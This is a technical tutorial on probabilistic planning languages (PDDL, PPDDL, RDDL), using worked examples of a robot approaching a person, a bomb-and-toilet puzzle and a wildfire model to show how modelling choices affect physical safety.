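# Specifying action effects under uncertainty: probabilistic planning languages, noisy sensors and physical safety

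## What a planning model says about an action

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a way to reach the goal. People write these inputs in a formal notation called a planning language. In the oldest planning languages, an action always has exactly the effects listed in its description. But robots slip, overshoot and misread their surroundings, so researchers have since built languages that can describe actions with several possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and sensors that can be wrong.

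This matters to anyone who has to stand near such a robot. A rule like "do not touch the person" constrains a planner only if someone has expressed it in terms of the model the planner searches, and that model has to represent the person, distance and contact. How much of physical safety people can specify this way depends first on how a planning language describes a single action.

### The contents of a planning problem

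Quartey's (2026) dissertation on robot planning, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, uses the example of a robot that has to bring a red book from a table to a sofa. The book, the table and the sofa are objects. The book's location and whether the robot is holding it are fluents, which are properties or quantities that can change as the robot acts. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can take the action, and effects, which are the changes the action makes. Picking up the book might require that the gripper is free and the book is within reach. Its effects are that the robot holds the book and the book is no longer on the table. The initial state lists what holds at the start, and the goal states what must hold at the end. The planner looks for a sequence of actions in which each one's effects supply the next one's preconditions: go to the table, pick up the book, go to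 the sofa, put the book down. The same action descriptions can be reused to move other objects, such as a vase.

The usual notation for such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on safe task planning for robots, calls the de facto standard for benchmarks in classical planning. ("Classical" means that effects are certain and that the planner has the whole state in front of it.) A PDDL model has two parts. The domain holds the predicates and the actions, and the problem holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. Here is a plain version of the pick-up action:

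```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?y) (on ?x ?y) (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (on ?x ?y))
               (not (gripper-empty))))
```

The names with question marks are variables: ?x is the thing to lift and ?y is the place it lies on. Suppose that there is also a mug, and that the state before the action consists of four facts:

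```
(robot-at table)  (on book table)  (on mug book)  (gripper-empty)
```

Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, an introductory survey, give the rule for executing an action as a small piece of set arithmetic. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all its preconditions, and the next state is then

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In words: take the old facts, strike out those the action deletes, and put in those it adds. With ?x as the book and ?y as the table, all three preconditions are among the four facts, so the action is applicable. It deletes (on book table) and (gripper-empty) and adds (holding book). What remains is

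```
(robot-at table)  (on mug book)  (holding book)
```

If the robot had been at the sofa, the first precondition would have failed and the planner could not have used the action at that point.

In *PDDL*, the manual that introduced the language, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) define a solution as any sequence of actions that is feasible from the initial state and leaves the goal true at the end. They wanted the notation to express only the "physics" of a domain, with no advice on which actions a planner should prefer. Under this definition, a feasible plan that reaches the goal is a solution whatever happens on the way, unless someone has added a further condition.

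### The frame problem

In the final state above, the mug is still on the book. The robot has just lifted the book into the air, yet the model shows no disturbance to the mug. The execution is correct, because the action does not mention the mug and PDDL leaves unchanged whatever an action does not mention.

The rule is an answer to the frame problem, the problem of saying what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with an example in which painting an object gives it a new colour and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. In ordinary logic, it follows that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because nothing in the two descriptions rules out that moving changes colours. Adding sentences which say that moving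 leaves colour unchanged and painting leaves position unchanged would fix this, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N such sentences, or close to a thousand for ten actions and a hundred properties.

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, the report on an early problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, met this difficulty in an earlier system that worked by pure theorem proving. Each time the robot moved, that system might have to prove afresh that some box was still where it had been. Their own convention was to name only the relations that an action affects and to assume that all others remain valid. PDDL took over the same convention: if an effect does not mention a predicate, its truth stays as it was. (Logical languages can get a similar economy from formulas known as successor-state axioms.)

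This convention works very well as notation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved. But the convention is only a short way of writing that everything else stays the same. It assumes that the list of effects is complete, which may not be true. This matters for safety because a harm that nobody wrote down is missing from the model. The planner cannot weigh the scalded hand against the delivered book, since no state it examines contains a scalded hand.

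The philosopher Dennett tells a well-known story about this in *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 has to save its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, which R1 pulls out of the room. R1 has the bomb's location stored, but it never infers that the bomb will come along. Its successor, R1D1, is built to deduce the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off after R1D1 has deduced that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls and has started a proof about how often the wheels will turn.

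A PDDL author can deal with R1's case by hand. The 1998 manual gives the example of a briefcase that someone carries between home and office. The action that moves the briefcase has an extra effect: for every object, *when* that object is in the briefcase, it moves too. If the action that moves the wagon had the same clause, the bomb would leave the room with the wagon in the model, and a planner with the goal of keeping the battery and bomb apart would reject the plan. PDDL can therefore express the danger, but the author has to think of including the wagon's effect on the objects it carries.

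A model can omit a danger in two ways, which need different repairs. The fluent may exist while the initial state omits the fact. PDDL normally treats any fact missing from the initial state as false, so if nobody enters that a person is sitting on the sofa, the sofa has no one on it in the model. Better perception could fix that. Or the fluent may not exist at all, as with the hot tea in the mug, and better perception can't help because the model has no way to represent the result. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) illustrates the second repair. The classical definition of a planning problem has no element for harm, so to study dangerous plans, the paper first has to add a "danger fluent", an integer that counts the dangers a plan has triggered so far.

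### Chance, faulty sensors and large models

So far, we have assumed that each action has one outcome. The standard model without that assumption is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of ending in state s′ after doing action *a* in state *s*. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives the example of an office robot that carries coffee. When the robot tries to leave the office, it reaches the next room with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1, regardless of how it got into the office.

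Such a robot needs a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state, rather than a fixed list of actions, because any step may fail. Under one policy, the coffee robot hands over the coffee if it is in the office and has coffee, and otherwise moves on to the next room.

An MDP still assumes that the robot sees the full state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the robot gets only observations, which may be wrong or may fit several states. It therefore has to act on a belief state, which gives a probability for each state it might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a probability of one third for each of those three. A move east works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west, but the robot stays put if the end of the row blocks it. If the robot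 tries to move east and does not see the goal, the probability that it is in cell 1 falls to 0.1, because it can be there only if the move failed. The probabilities for cells 2 and 4 rise to 0.45 each, so the robot has learned something about its position even though the three cells look identical.

MDPs in this raw form have a problem with size. Six features describe the coffee robot's world: its location and the tidiness of the lab, with five values each, and four yes-or-no features such as whether it has coffee. That makes 400 states, so a full table of transition probabilities for a single action has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) replaces the table with a graph that gives the probability of each variable at the next step from a few variables at this step. If the robot only moves, its next location depends on its present location alone, which takes 5 × 5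 = 25 numbers. Tidiness takes another 25 and the four yes-or-no features take four each, so the DBN given by Boutilier and colleagues has 66 numbers in all.

The saving shrinks as features depend more on each other. A mild form of the frame problem also returns, because the author of a DBN has to state that each unaffected variable keeps its value, whereas STRIPS and PDDL assume this. Doing so takes some work, but it makes the author consider every variable once.

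Planning languages also shorten a model by letting one template stand for many actions. The pick-up action above is such a template, and most planners begin by grounding it, which means replacing it with all its instances for the objects at hand. With a book, a mug, a table and a sofa, its two variables give 4 × 4 = 16 instances, including nonsensical ones such as lifting the table off the mug. With a hundred objects there are 10,000. Declaring types for the variables removes the nonsensical instances, but the number still grows quickly as objects are added, so a one-page model can produce a very large planning problem.

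Most later planning languages inherited the scheme of preconditions, added facts and deleted facts that Fikes and Nilsson (1971) published in *STRIPS*. By the 1990s different research groups had their own dialects, so a committee drew up PDDL for the 1998 planning competition to let planners compete on the same problems. According to ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, the 2000 competition used a smaller core of the language, and every later version builds on that core. PDDL 2.1 added numbers and actions with a duration, and PDDL 3.0 added conditions on the whole course of a plan. PPDDL, from 2004, attached probabilities to the effects of PDDL actions. RDDL, from 2010, departs from PDDL by describing how each fluent changes from one step to the next, as a DBN does. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, note that RDDL can also describe partly observed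 worlds and that it entered the planning competition in 2011.

### A robot, a person and three questions

One small example is enough to compare these languages on safety. A robot approaches a person along a row of cells, and the person, for now, stands still. The state is the distance between them in cells. The command "advance" moves the robot one cell with probability 0.9 and two cells with probability 0.1. A range sensor gives the true distance with probability 0.8, one cell too high with probability 0.1, and one cell too low with probability 0.1. A distance of 0 or less is contact. Negative distances are included because a robot that is one cell from the person and moves two cells has a computed distance of −1.

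The numbers are invented, but both faults are ordinary. Kaelbling and colleagues open their paper with an office robot that sometimes moves too far and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner.

Suppose the robot's owner requires the chance of contact during the approach to stay below one in a thousand. Classical PDDL cannot express this constraint because it has no probabilities. A language with probabilities might not be able to either, since it could let us specify that an action slips one time in ten without letting us limit the combined risk of all the slips in a plan.

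A constraint can be valid syntax even if no available planner can enforce it, or enforce it in time. The 1998 PDDL manual predicts that few planners will handle the whole language, and it has each domain declare the features it uses so that a planner can skip domains it can't handle. The gap between what the language can express and what planners can handle is wider for POMDPs. Wertheim and Brafman report that planners that compute a full policy in advance struggle with large state spaces, and that those that choose one action at a time make suboptimal choices when time is short.

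Nilsson and Fikes warned against confusing an operator with its routine. Applying the operator changes a description inside the planner, while running the routine moves the robot, and nothing in the planner guarantees that the two agree. On a wet floor the robot might slip three times in ten, and the person might step forward. The cells are also a simplification. Wertheim and Brafman point out that a planner may work with a location called "kitchen" where the navigation software needs coordinates. Similarly, a distance of one cell can cover anything from a comfortable gap to a hand's breadth. Robots usually handle such errors by replanning after an unexpected observation, which works when a book has fallen on the floor but is less useful when the unexpected event is contact with the person.

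People often confuse these questions, especially when they call a plan "verified". Quartey avoids this by speaking of robots whose behaviour people can assess under the assumptions of their models. A planner could correctly prove that the approach meets the one-in-a-thousand limit even though the slip probability of 0.1 is a guess.

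## Effects with probabilities: PPDDL

PPDDL, the Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language, uses only one new kind of effect to describe a robot that slips one time in ten. Younes and Littman designed the language for the first probabilistic track of the International Planning Competition in 2004 and define it in *PPDDL1.0*. Researchers still use it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Constructing Planning Domain Models from Clinical Narratives* (2026), for example, uses PPDDL to model medical care.

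### The probabilistic effect

The new construct is a list of outcomes, each with its probability in front:

```
(probabilistic p1 e1 p2 e2 ... pk ek)
```

One of the effects e1 to ek occurs, and their probabilities must sum to 1. If the listed probabilities sum to less, PPDDL assigns the remainder to an empty effect. For example, `(probabilistic 0.9 (wet))` makes `(wet)` true with probability 0.9 and changes nothing with probability 0.1.

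PDDL assumes that facts an effect doesn't mention stay the same. PPDDL also assumes that nothing happens in the cases an effect doesn't mention, which is convenient but slightly dangerous. Someone who gives a successful grasp a probability of 0.97 and doesn't think about the other 0.03 has modelled a gripper that sometimes does nothing but never drops anything.

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) gives a fuller example, in which a café robot picks up an item. The robot ends up holding the item with probability 0.7, the robot loses its charge with probability 0.2, and nothing changes with probability 0.1. The paper's program finds such probabilities by running an unfamiliar robot through tests, usually in a simulator, and counting how often each outcome occurs.

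An outcome can itself contain conditions and further probabilistic effects. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a coffee robot. If the robot is in the office with coffee, delivery succeeds with probability 0.8. In the remaining 0.2, a second probabilistic effect makes the robot lose the coffee half the time, so the coffee is lost with probability 0.1 and nothing changes with probability 0.1. Any nested effect can be rewritten without nesting, but the result can be exponentially longer.

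### The bomb and the toilet

Younes and colleagues introduce the language with an old puzzle. One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in the toilet defuses it. Each dunk also clogs the toilet with probability 0.05. With shorter names than theirs, the core of the model is:

```
(:action dunk
  :parameters (?p)
  :effect (and (when (bomb-in ?p) (defused))
               (probabilistic 0.05 (clogged))))

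(:init (probabilistic 0.5 (bomb-in parcel-a)
                      0.5 (bomb-in parcel-b)))
(:goal (and (defused) (not (clogged))))
```

The first part of the effect is an ordinary PDDL conditional effect, which defuses the bomb *when* it is in this package. The second part gives a 0.05 probability of a clog and leaves the remaining 0.95 implicit. The initial state is also probabilistic, as if an extra action had placed the bomb at random just before the start.

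No action unclogs the toilet, so a clog puts the goal out of reach for good. A state like that is a dead end.

If the bomb's location is observable, the planner will dunk only that package and succeed with probability 0.95. Otherwise it may have to dunk both packages, and the toilet stays clear after two dunks with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. PPDDL can express uncertainty about the bomb's initial location, but it has no construct for a sensing action, such as sniffing a package, that would reveal the location partway through the plan.

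The goal means something different than in classical PDDL, because no plan here is certain to reach it. By default, the solution to a PPDDL problem is the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal. If the domain declares rewards, the default is the policy with the highest expected reward. An author can override either default with an explicit metric, such as maximising or minimising the probability of reaching the goal.

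Rewards go into a special fluent called `reward`, which starts at zero and which effects can only increase or decrease. Preconditions and conditions may not refer to it. This simplifies planning by keeping the running total out of the state, but an author who records harm as negative reward needs a separate fluent to write a rule such as "stop if the harm so far exceeds 10".

### From an effect to a network

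Younes and colleagues define effects recursively, building large ones from small ones. An effect is one of the following:

- ⊤, which changes nothing
- b or ¬b, which makes a fact true or false
- r ↑ v, which adds v to the reward
- c ▷ e, which applies effect e if condition c holds now
- e₁ ∧ … ∧ eₙ, which applies several effects together
- p₁e₁ | … | pₙeₙ, which applies one of several effects by chance

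Each case has a rule for building a DBN, the graph that gives each variable's probability at the next step. The graph for dunking parcel A has two nodes, one for now and one for the next step, for each of four facts: the bomb is in A, the bomb is in B, the toilet is clogged, and the bomb is defused.

1. Start with the empty effect. An arrow runs from each fact to its own next-step copy, which keeps the old value with probability 1.
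2. For the effect "defused", cut the arrow into the next-step copy of that fact and set the copy to true with probability 1.
3. Put the condition around it. The next-step copy of "defused" now depends on whether the bomb is in A. If it is, the copy is true. If not, the copy keeps the old value, so the old arrow comes back.
4. For the chance of a clog, add an auxiliary variable with two values, "clog" with probability 0.05 and "no clog" with probability 0.95. It has no incoming arrows. An arrow runs from it to the next-step copy of "clogged", which becomes true on "clog" and otherwise keeps its old value.
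5. Combine the parts. A fact that one part changes takes its new value from that part, and a fact that no part changes keeps its value.

Here, 0.05 could have gone straight into the table for "clogged", but the auxiliary variable matters when one outcome changes two facts. Both facts then get an arrow from the same auxiliary variable, so they change together or not at all. Without it, the graph would give the wrong probability of both facts changing together, even if the probability for each fact was right.

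The construction needs at most one auxiliary variable for each probabilistic effect, so the number of nodes stays modest, but the tables can still grow. In the coffee example, whether the user has coffee after the delivery depends on four variables, so the table has sixteen rows. Conditional effects can make the tables exponentially larger unless the planner uses a more compact format.

### The approach in PPDDL

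The command "advance" from the running example looks like this in PPDDL:

```
(:action advance
  :precondition (> (distance) 0)
  :effect (probabilistic
    0.9 (and (decrease (distance) 1)
             (when (<= (distance) 1) (contact)))
    0.1 (and (decrease (distance) 2)
             (when (<= (distance) 2) (contact)))))
```

The conditions refer to the distance before the move. No action ever deletes `(contact)`, so the model keeps a permanent record that the robot touched the person. (The 2004 competition used numbers only for rewards, so its planners would have needed a separate fact for each distance.)

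If the robot starts at distance 3 and advances twice, it avoids contact with the person only when neither move slips, which has probability 0.9² = 0.81. The probability of contact is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, 190 times the owner's limit of one in a thousand.

A policy that stops at distance 1 does better than a fixed list of two moves. If the first move slips, the robot is already at distance 1, so it skips the second move. It makes contact only if the first move is normal and the second slips, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This improvement depends on the robot knowing its true distance after the first move.

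Neither default objective enforces the owner's limit. If the goal is to stand at distance 1 without contact, the planner finds the policy most likely to succeed, however low that probability is. With rewards, the result depends on the penalty assigned to an injury. If arrival is worth 20 and contact carries a penalty of 100, one more advance from distance 2 has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. This is better than standing still, so the planner chooses to advance despite a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone. An author could instead define contact as the "goal" and have the planner minimise its probability, but never moving would fully meet that objective.

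#### When two effects share a cause

Now let the robot carry a cup of hot tea, and let every slip also spill it. The correct model puts the spill inside the 0.1 outcome, next to the two-cell move. But an author might well describe the tea separately:

```
(and (probabilistic 0.9 (decrease (distance) 1)
                    0.1 (decrease (distance) 2))
     (probabilistic 0.1 (spilled)))
```

Younes and Littman's rule for separate probabilistic effects in a conjunction amounts to multiplying the probabilities of their outcomes, so the second version treats the slip and the spill as independent.

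| Result of one advance | Spill inside the slip outcome | Spill as a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two cells, tea spilled | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Two cells, no spill | 0 | 0.09 |
| One cell, tea spilled | 0 | 0.09 |
| One cell, no spill | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Both versions give a slip probability of 0.1 and a spill probability of 0.1, so checking each number separately would not reveal the error. From distance 2, the probability that the robot hits the person while spilling hot tea is 0.1 in the first version, but the second understates it as 0.01. The second version also overstates the probability that at least one thing goes wrong, giving 0.19 instead of 0.1. If the slip and spill probabilities were both 0.03, the second version would put the probability of the combined accident at 0.0009, just inside the owner's limit, when the correct figure is 0.03, thirty times the limit.

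The same mistake can occur across successive actions. Suppose the floor is wet with probability 0.2, and the robot slips half the time on a wet floor and never on a dry one. The robot still slips on each advance with probability 0.1 overall. From distance 4, two advances cause contact only if the robot slips on both. A model that omits the floor's condition gives this a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the true probability is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. PPDDL can represent this correctly with a fact for the wet floor and a probabilistic initial state, but as with R1's wagon, the model's author has to think of including them.

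### The 2004 competition

Stating a chance of harm is of little use if planners ignore it, and the first competition gave surprising evidence on whether they do. Ten planners from seven groups competed on twenty problems from eight domains. Because actions could fail, planners chose one action at a time instead of submitting a finished plan. A server sent the planner a state, the planner replied with an action, and the server sampled the outcome and sent the next state. Each planner had 15 minutes to complete 30 runs of each problem. A run scored the reward for the goal, if the planner reached it, minus the cost of the actions, and unfinished runs scored zero.

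The overall winner was FF-Replan, which discarded the probabilities. As Yoon, Fern and Givan describe in *FF-Replan*, it replaced each probabilistic effect with its most likely outcome, which turned the problem into a classical one. It gave that problem to FF, a fast classical planner, and followed the resulting plan until something unexpected happened. Then it planned again from the new state.

The choice of problems explains much of this. Fourteen of the twenty came from Blocksworld, where the planner stacks blocks, and Boxworld, where it ships boxes between cities. A block slips onto the table a quarter of the time, and a truck gets lost a fifth of the time. Recovering from either mishap takes only a few extra steps. FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 runs on twelve of these fourteen problems.

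FF-Replan did much worse on the rest. In Zeno Travel, each attempt to board a plane succeeds with probability 1/20, so the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. FF-Replan deleted the successful outcome and failed all 30 runs of a problem that could be solved by retrying. Yoon and colleagues later tested a version that turns every outcome into a separate action, and it solved all 30.

This later version is also flawed, because it lets the planner choose which outcome an action has. In the example of the robot approaching the person, it would split "advance" into "advance one cell" and "advance two cells". From distance 3, the shortest plan to reach distance 1 is then a single "advance two cells", which the real robot does by accident one time in ten.

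Three of the other problems contain dead ends, and on these both versions fell far short of the best possible success rates. In Exploding Blocksworld, a block that the planner puts down may explode and destroy whatever is under it. In Tireworld, a car without a spare may get a flat tyre. In Towers of Hanoise, a noisy version of the Towers of Hanoi, the planner may lose a disk forever. The table compares the best possible success rates, as Younes and colleagues calculated them, with the results of the runs that Yoon and colleagues report.

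| Problem | Best possible success rate | Most likely outcome only | Every outcome as an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld | 0.49 | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Tireworld | just over 0.57 | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Towers of Hanoise | about 0.62 | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Tireworld shows most clearly why FF-Replan can fail. Each drive between towns causes a flat with probability 0.15. The shortest route takes nine drives and passes no spares, so it succeeds with probability 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23. A longer route passes spares that the car can pick up. FF-Replan plans with a model that has no flat tyres, so it has no reason to collect spares and takes the shortest route. It succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, almost exactly the predicted 23%.

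Planners that did use the probabilities were not reliably better. None of the other entrants solved Exploding Blocksworld even once. A bug in the server let one planner carry out actions whose preconditions did not hold, so it appeared to beat the best possible score in Tireworld.

### When replanning is not enough

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked which problems a planner handles worse if it discards the probabilities, and called these problems "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal summary of their work, gives three conditions. There must be more than one way to the goal. The planner must have a choice that affects which way it goes. And there must be a dead end that the planner can make less likely by choosing well among options that could each still lead to the goal.

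Their smallest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Someone below will certainly put the ladder back if asked. Climbing down without it is quicker, but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Two ways of simplifying the problem both lead the planner to climb. If it keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, the climb always works in its model. If it turns each outcome into a separate action, it picks "climb and survive".

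A third method in the summary solves this case. It also makes each outcome an action, but assigns an outcome of probability p a cost of −log p. Surviving the climb then has a cost of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, while the ladder has a cost of 0 because it is certain, so the planner calls for help. This method still fails on many other problems because it scores one path at a time, and a policy's chance of success may come from several paths together.

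The same applies to the robot approaching the person once it has a safer option. Suppose a second command, "creep", always moves it exactly one cell but takes two steps. The best policy from distance 3 is to advance once and, if the robot is then at distance 2, creep the last cell. This policy never causes contact. FF-Replan would advance both times, because in its model both commands move one cell and "advance" is quicker. It would hit the person with probability 0.09 and could respond only after contact.

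The robot usually cannot undo an injury, but an injury is a dead end in a PPDDL model only if the author makes it one. If the author deletes `(contact)` from the model above and adds a command to back up, a robot that has struck the person can reverse one cell and reach its goal, so the planner would treat the collision as a short detour.

Checking for dead ends in the simplified problem, where every outcome is a separate action, finds only some of them. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) notes that a dead end in the simplified problem is also a dead end in the original, but not the other way round. The check therefore finds states from which even perfect luck would not help, but misses those from which the robot can reach the goal only by luck.

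Yoon and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps the fast classical planner. The program randomly fixes in advance how each action will turn out at each future step, finds a plan for that future, and records the plan's first action. It repeats this many times and takes the action it recorded most often. In the roof example, the fall would occur in about 40% of the sampled futures. Yoon and colleagues also built a prototype of a simpler method, which tries each possible action in simulation and lets FF-Replan continue from there. The prototype clearly improved results on the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld.

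FF-Replan's original idea remains influential in robotics. *POrTAL* (2025), a planner for robots with incomplete information, also simplifies the problem and calls a classical planner, but it tries to avoid considering only one possibility at a time, as FF-Replan does. In its example, a robot looking for a cup should check the kitchen table on its way to the desk. FF-Replan would generally go to the desk first and then turn back, which wastes some time but injures no one.

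### What PPDDL1.0 leaves out

Some omissions were deliberate. Younes and Littman's competition slides, *IPC 2004 Probabilistic Planning Track*, list discrete time, a finite set of states and full observability as restrictions on the models.

PPDDL assumes full observability, so it cannot model the robot's reliance on its range sensor. A modeler could add a fluent for the sensor reading and have each action set it to the true distance with probability 0.8. But the planner would still receive the true distance as part of the state, because PPDDL has no way to hide it. The 0.09 policy above would therefore appear available to a robot whose sensor is wrong one time in five. The competition had a separate category for the opposite extreme, in which planners observe nothing during execution.

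PPDDL1.0 also has no actions with a duration. Zeno Travel works around this by using one action to start boarding and another to complete it with probability 1/20 at each step. The duration is therefore random and has no upper limit. After 60 steps, boarding is still unfinished with a probability of nearly 5%. This is a poor model of a robot's brakes, because their safety case may depend on a guaranteed stopping time.

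Younes's earlier proposal, *Extending PDDL to Model Stochastic Decision Processes*, included actions with random delays, exogenous events, and goals in a probabilistic logic that could express conditions the robot must maintain or prevent. PPDDL1.0 adopted none of these, and its goals describe only the state in which execution should end.

In PPDDL1.0's grammar, a probability is a plain number between 0 and 1, so it cannot be a formula over the state. If the chance of a slip rises with the robot's speed, the author has to write a separate `when` clause for each speed. Ten levels each of speed, load and wetness would require a thousand clauses. pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Lab AAAI 2024 Part 1* (2024), a tutorial on the later language RDDL, lists complex state-dependent probabilities among the features PPDDL lacks, along with independent actions and events that occur at the same time.

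## Simultaneous actions and outside events: RDDL

A PPDDL action lists everything that can happen when the robot takes it. This becomes awkward when several things happen in one step, such as when two robots move at once or a person walks about while a robot works. RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, organises the model by fluent instead. The modeller writes one formula for each fluent, which gives its next value whatever caused the change.

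Scott Sanner published RDDL in 2010. His *Discrete and Continuous Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL* (2012) gives simultaneous actions and independent outside events as the primary reason for leaving PPDDL. Six elevators that can each go up, go down or stay have 3⁶ = 729 joint moves, and a PPDDL author would have to write each one as a separate action. *Transfer of Deep Reactive Policies for MDP Planning* (2018) notes that converting RDDL models to PPDDL causes the same exponential growth in the number of actions.

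Applying the effects of six separate actions at once would avoid the long list, but effects can conflict. If two elevators open their doors to the same waiting passenger, each action puts the passenger in a different elevator. PDDL 2.1 forbids conflicting actions in the same step. Sanner points out that this rule suits chance effects badly, because most of them have some chance of conflicting. In RDDL, a single formula determines the passenger's location, so the modeler has to specify in that formula which elevator the passenger enters.

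### The parts of a model

pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*, the reference for the current version, has five kinds of fluent:

| Kind | Role | Example for the approaching robot |
|---|---|---|
| State fluent | Changes from step to step | Distance to the person |
| Action fluent | Set by the planner | Whether to advance |
| Intermediate fluent | Computed within a step | Whether the wheels slip |
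| Observation fluent | What the planner gets to see | The range reading |
| Non-fluent | Constant | The probability of a slip |

In RDDL, a fluent's value can be true or false, an integer, a real number, or one of a list of named values. Because actions are fluents too, a planner can take several actions in the same step, up to a maximum set in the problem description.

The formula for a fluent is called a conditional probability function, and an apostrophe marks the value at the next step, as in `distance'`. It can contain arithmetic, logic, if-then-else and random draws. `Bernoulli(p)` is true with probability p, `Poisson` gives random counts, and `Normal`, `Uniform` and about a dozen others give random real numbers. The parameters of these draws can themselves be formulas. A slip probability that depends on speed, load and wetness, which took a thousand clauses in PPDDL, takes one line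 here:

```
slip = Bernoulli(0.001 * speed * load * wetness);
```

This freedom also lets modelers write invalid formulas. *Introduction to MDP Modeling and Interaction via RDDL and pyRDDLGym* (Sanner and Taitler, 2024) models a Mars rover whose position error grows with the distance it drives. It sets the variance of the error to a constant times `xMove`, which is negative when the rover drives backwards. A variance can't be negative, so the formula needs `abs[xMove]`. PPDDL's plain numbers prevent this kind of mistake, but they also rule out useful formulas.

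Once the author supplies the objects, the formulas define a DBN with one extra node for the reward. The reward is also a formula, and the planner must maximise its expected sum over a fixed number of steps. Sanner and Taitler suggest reading the formulas as sampling instructions. A simulator can follow them from top to bottom to produce one possible future, and a planner can analyse the same text to find which fluents depend on which.

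As with any DBN, the author also has to state when a fluent keeps its value, for example by ending a formula with "else `distance`".

### A wildfire

The standard teaching example comes from *Fighting Wildfires*, a tutorial by Sanner, Taitler and others. The map is a grid of cells, some of which are targets, such as schools or houses. In each step, an emergency manager can put out the fire in a burning cell or cut the fuel out of a cell that isn't a target. The core of the model is below, slightly rearranged and with each cell identified by one variable instead of two coordinates. The symbols `^`, `|` and `~` mean "and", "or" and "not".

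```
fires-near(?c) = [sum_{?d: cell} (NEIGHBOR(?c, ?d) ^ burning(?d))];

burning'(?c) =
    if (put-out(?c) | out-of-fuel(?c)) then false
    else if (burning(?c)) then true
    else if (TARGET(?c) ^ (fires-near(?c) == 0)) then false
    else Bernoulli(1.0 / (1.0 + exp[4.5 - fires-near(?c)]));

out-of-fuel'(?c) =
    out-of-fuel(?c) | burning(?c) | (cut-out(?c) ^ ~TARGET(?c));
```

The first line counts the burning neighbours, treating true as 1 and false as 0. If this number is n, a cell with fuel ignites with probability 1/(1 + exp(4.5 − n)):

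| Burning neighbours | Probability of igniting in one step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 (0 for a target) |
| 1 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.378 |
| 8 | 0.971 |

Ignition is sampled independently for each cell. In the tutorial's example, the grid has nine cells, the fire starts in a corner, and two of the three cells next to it are targets. Each of those targets ignites in the first step with probability 0.029, so the probability that at least one ignites is about 0.058. The same RDDL formulas apply to a grid of any size, including a 10 × 10 grid, which has 200 true-or-false state fluents and therefore 2²⁰⁰ possible states.

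The penalties are 5 for cutting out fuel, 10 for putting out a fire, 5 per step for each burning cell that isn't a target, and 100 per step for each target that is burning or has burned. A burning cell is out of fuel at the next step even if the firefighters put it out immediately, and a target without fuel keeps incurring the penalty of 100 per step. Putting out a burning school therefore doesn't reduce the penalty for the school, and is useful only if the fire might spread.

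Spreading an action's effects over several formulas makes it easier to leave one out. A slide in Sanner's *Introduction to Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL* (2018) shows a shorter version of the domain in which `cut-out` appears in the reward but in neither of the two formulas, so cutting out fuel lowers the reward and does nothing else. The omission may just come from shortening the domain for the slide, but a PPDDL author who wrote a `cut-out` action with no effects would probably notice. Sanner also concedes that an effect-based notation would be easier to write, but leaves open how it would resolve conflicts between simultaneous actions.

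### A person who moves

RDDL needs no special construct for outside (exogenous) events. In pyRDDLGym's elevator example, the formula for whether someone is waiting on a floor includes a random draw for new arrivals, whatever the elevators are doing.

The robot approaching a person can have the same feature. So far, the person has stood still. Now suppose that in each step the person moves one cell towards the robot with probability 0.05, whatever the robot does:

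```
slip         = Bernoulli(0.1);
person-steps = Bernoulli(0.05);

distance' = distance - [if (advance) then 1 + slip else 0]
                     - person-steps;
contact'  = contact | (distance' <= 0);
```

The distance formula subtracts both movements, so it covers every combination of what the robot and the person do. The contact formula uses the new distance and keeps a record of any earlier contact.

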